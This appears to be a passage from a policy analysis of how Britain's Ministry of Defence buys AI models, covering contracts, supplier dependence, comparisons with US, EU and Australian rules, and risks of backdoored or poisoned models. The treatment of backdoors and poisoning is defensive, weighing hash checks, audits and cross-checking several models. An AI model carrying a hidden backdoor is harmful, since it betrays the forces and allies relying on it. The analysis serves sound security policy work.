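- £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will use AI to find software flaws
- £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in important networks
- £40 million for a unit to deal with threats from AI agents.

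These sums pay for testing AI and using it in cyber defence, not for training a British alternative to the leading models. A minister defended the spending by arguing that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). "Overseas" includes the United States, so the remark goes further than Barclay's foreword, although one quotation does not change policy.

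The National Cyber Action Plan was originally due by the end of 2025 as a new national strategy. The government renamed it, then postponed it in July 2026 when Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister. In late November officials were aiming for 9 December. On 3 December the Cabinet Office still promised it for "later this month" in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), and CNA reported in *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* that it was due the following week.

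The plan's treatment of AI suppliers is therefore unknown. Martin's sources expect the plan to have three pillars, on threat, growth and resilience. The government has said that a voluntary pledge for companies, covering supply-chain risks, is central to the plan. The measures it announced on 3 December concern ransomware, which is malicious software that locks or steals data so that attackers can demand payment.

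### The Ministry of Defence's own rules

The MoD deals with military AI more directly, but most of its documents are instructions for its own staff. In the *Defence AI Strategy* of June 2022, it set out how it would become "AI ready", adopt AI quickly and strengthen the British industry that supplies it. These goals put no duties on a company that sells the department a model.

Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, followed in November 2024. It turns the MoD's five ethical principles for AI into requirements for the people who develop, buy and use AI systems. One principle is that systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The team responsible for the drone-footage model could show that it works reliably in snow by running it on snow scenes, but the team has no comparable test for backdoors.

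Since 2023 the MoD has also followed a policy called Secure by Design, which makes each project team responsible for managing cyber risk throughout a system's life, including risk from suppliers. Previously, specialist accreditors approved a system's security. The policy suits AI models better than a single approval because suppliers keep updating them. But the team can manage an update only if the supplier announces it, and whether the supplier does so depends on the contract.

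The *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025 called for a rapid shift towards AI and autonomy, and for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. The government accepted all 62 recommendations. The review sets priorities for government and does not regulate suppliers, but carrying it out will make the armed forces depend on more of them.

A supplier's duties therefore come mainly from its contract. DEFCON 658, the MoD's standard cyber security condition, requires contractors to meet security controls, report incidents and pass the requirements on to subcontractors. It mainly protects the contractor's computer systems and the MoD's information on them. The condition makes it harder for an intruder to replace the drone-footage model before delivery, but does not require the contractor to show that the model is free of backdoors.

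For that model, the MoD could add clauses that require the supplier to provide a full record of the base model and training data, give notice before any change to the weights, and allow the MoD to audit the training. It could also require compliance with ETSI's AI security standard. A supplier that hosts its model might agree to leave a copy with a third party, who would release it to the MoD if the service ended. The largest suppliers can refuse such terms more easily than a small contractor can, so the MoD may have the least control over the suppliers it depends on most.

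### Three suppliers under the values test

Suppose the MoD applies Barclay's criterion to three options for supplying the staff assistant: a Chinese open-weight model that the MoD would download, an American model that its developer hosts, and a foreign open-weight model that a British firm fine-tunes before delivering the weights.

| Question | Chinese open-weight model | American hosted model | British firm with a foreign base |
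|---|---|---|---|
| Does it pass the values test? | No | Yes | The firm does; the base may not |
| Can someone withdraw it? | Not after the download | Yes, the supplier or the US government | The firm can stop support, but the MoD can keep the weights if its contract allows |
| Can someone change it without the MoD's knowledge? | Not if the MoD checks the hash | Yes | Not if the MoD checks the hash |
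| Can the MoD examine the weights? | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if the contract allows |

The values test allows the option that gives the MoD least control over the file but not the one that gives it most. This can still be the right decision, because China is more likely than the United States to want British forces to fail. But the test measures only that likelihood, not how easily the MoD could lose the service or notice a change, so an American supplier could pass and still leave the MoD heavily dependent.

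The British firm is the hardest case. If its model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, the supplier is British but most of the technology was developed in China. The strategy does not set a threshold for how much foreign work makes a technology foreign. The MoD could judge the product by where the original training took place, which would rule it out, or by who controls the company, which would allow it.

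Procurement law has a similar gap. Under the Procurement Act 2023, ministers can bar a supplier from public contracts on national security grounds. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights for free sells nothing to the MoD and is not a subcontractor of the British firm that uses them, so barring the developer would probably not keep its model out of defence systems.

The strategy also refers to limiting reliance rather than ending it, so the MoD could follow it by using a Chinese model for a minor task that staff can do by other means and refusing it for targeting. To apply the criterion this way, officials would need to know which services would stop without each model, but the MoD does not even centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents.

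### How the United States, the EU and Australia differ

The United States has the most specific rules for defence, including the DeepSeek ban. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, also tells officials to examine rivals' AI systems for security weaknesses, including possible backdoors. The plan treats allies mainly as customers. So that they do not turn to rivals, it aims to export American chips, models and software to them together. Britain's dependence on American models is therefore partly a goal of American policy.

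In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify countries of concern and restrict their high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. It would start with mobile networks, where removing these suppliers would be compulsory. The EU's AI Act already requires makers of high-risk AI systems to guard, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. But it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the rule would not protect a European army that buys the drone-footage model for military use.

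The EU is also more openly concerned about dependence on friendly countries. In its *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025, the Commission encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, with a focus on open-source products.

Australia assesses suppliers by who controls them. In the *2023–2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy*, it promised a framework for judging the security risks of technology vendors. In July 2024, a binding direction required government bodies to identify and manage risks of foreign ownership, control or influence in the technology they buy. The direction does not name any country, but Australia has separately ordered departments to remove DeepSeek's products. Australia also accepts dependence on its main ally, the United States. In 2024 it chose the American firm Amazon Web Services to build a cloud for its top-secret data, at a cost of at least A$2 billion.

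| | Which suppliers count as risky? | Do the rules name AI models? | Do the duties bind? | How do they treat dependence on allies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Those from regimes with different values, or "non-allied" sources | AI in general, but not weights, training data or updates | The strategy does not; contracts and some laws do | As acceptable, despite a general promise to find concentrated supply chains |
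| US | DeepSeek by name; others linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Yes | Yes, for defence contractors | Mainly as a market for American technology |
| EU | Suppliers from countries of concern, under the proposal | Yes, in the AI Act | Partly: the AI Act does but exempts defence; the Cybersecurity Act was a proposal | As a weakness to reduce by buying European |
| Australia | Any supplier under risky foreign control or influence | DeepSeek's products by name; otherwise technology in general | Yes, for government bodies | As acceptable, with close American partners |

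Australia's test is easier to apply than Britain's because officials can check ownership and legal control against records, whereas they could argue indefinitely about shared values. It would also require them to assess an American supplier rather than pass it automatically. However, it would identify the Qwen base in the British firm's product only if officials applied it to each component. The EU comes closest to regulating the attack itself, which matters because poisoned components are dangerous whoever supplies them, but it leaves out the armed forces. None of these approaches gives a military buyer a binding rule that covers both a model's origin and its behaviour.

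### Domestic models

A government has the most power over developers on its own territory. It can vet their staff, inspect their training data and audit the training. These checks would help most against a hostile supplier, which has the best chance of any attacker of hiding a backdoor. Buying from a domestic developer also means that no foreign government can forbid the sale.

The computing power needed to train a model from scratch depends on the model. Image-recognition models such as those in the YOLO family have at most tens of millions of weights, so a British contractor could train the drone-footage model without a supercomputer. A language model for headquarters staff is much larger. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 30.8 million hours of H100 chip time. Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of a similar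 class. The same training would occupy all of them for about 236 days, and no other researcher could use the machine during that time.

DeepSeek reported using much less computing for the final training run of its V3 model, about 2.8 million chip-hours on a related chip. Isambard-AI could supply that much in about three weeks. This estimate leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs, and a British team would first need comparable skills and data. The calculation suggests that Britain could train a useful language model of its own, but keeping up with the leading developers would take much more computing every year.

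A domestic developer would collect text from the same web pages that attackers can poison, and it could employ a disloyal engineer. Isambard-AI's chips come from the American company NVIDIA, so Britain would still depend on the United States for hardware. A foreign company could also buy the developer. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, and SoftBank of Japan bought the Bristol chip designer Graphcore in 2024. Ministers can now block such a sale under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but they may then have to support a company that cannot raise enough money at home.

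### Allied supply

Buying from allies gives the MoD much better models than Britain could afford to build alone. It also helps forces that fight together share data and methods, and when one ally finds a flaw, the discovery can protect the others. A weaker domestic model used as a staff assistant would slow work and cause more mistakes every day, while the MoD might never lose access to an American one.

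In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme. Maxar, the supplier, had no quarrel with Ukraine but was following its government's decision. Washington restored its support within days, after talks between the two governments, but Ukrainian forces had gone without the service during the war. Access to an American-hosted AI model could stop in the same way. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier's own quarrel with Washington can also disrupt its other customers.

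Allies that rely on the same supplier also share the same faults. If ten allied forces use the same base model, a single backdoor in it exposes all ten, and an enemy could save it for an operation in which they fight together.

### Several suppliers

An example with invented figures illustrates the case for using several suppliers. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that the MoD loses any one supplier for reasons particular to that company, and a further 2% chance that the US government cuts the MoD off from every American supplier at once.

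| Suppliers of the same service | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| One American | 6.9% |
| Two American | 2.2% |
| One American and one from elsewhere | 0.3% |

Adding a second American supplier removes most of the commercial risk but none of the political risk. Adding a non-American supplier reduces both, provided its product doesn't run on an American cloud or a base model that the same order would cut off. Britain's contract with Arondite for interchangeable models makes it easier to add either kind of supplier.

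Each new supplier also gives attackers another way in. If each model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, a ministry that uses three unrelated models for three tasks has about a 3% chance of using at least one with a backdoor. Adding suppliers can therefore increase the risk of tampering, even though it makes the service less vulnerable to a supplier's withdrawal.

The MoD can avoid this trade-off by running the three models on the same task and accepting an answer only when two agree. An attacker would then have to backdoor two of them with the same trigger. Running all three roughly triples the cost of computing and testing. That is affordable for a small image model that marks vehicles, and its answers are easy to compare. The method is harder to use for a staff assistant, because two correct summaries can differ in wording and in what they leave out, so someone would have to read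 both.
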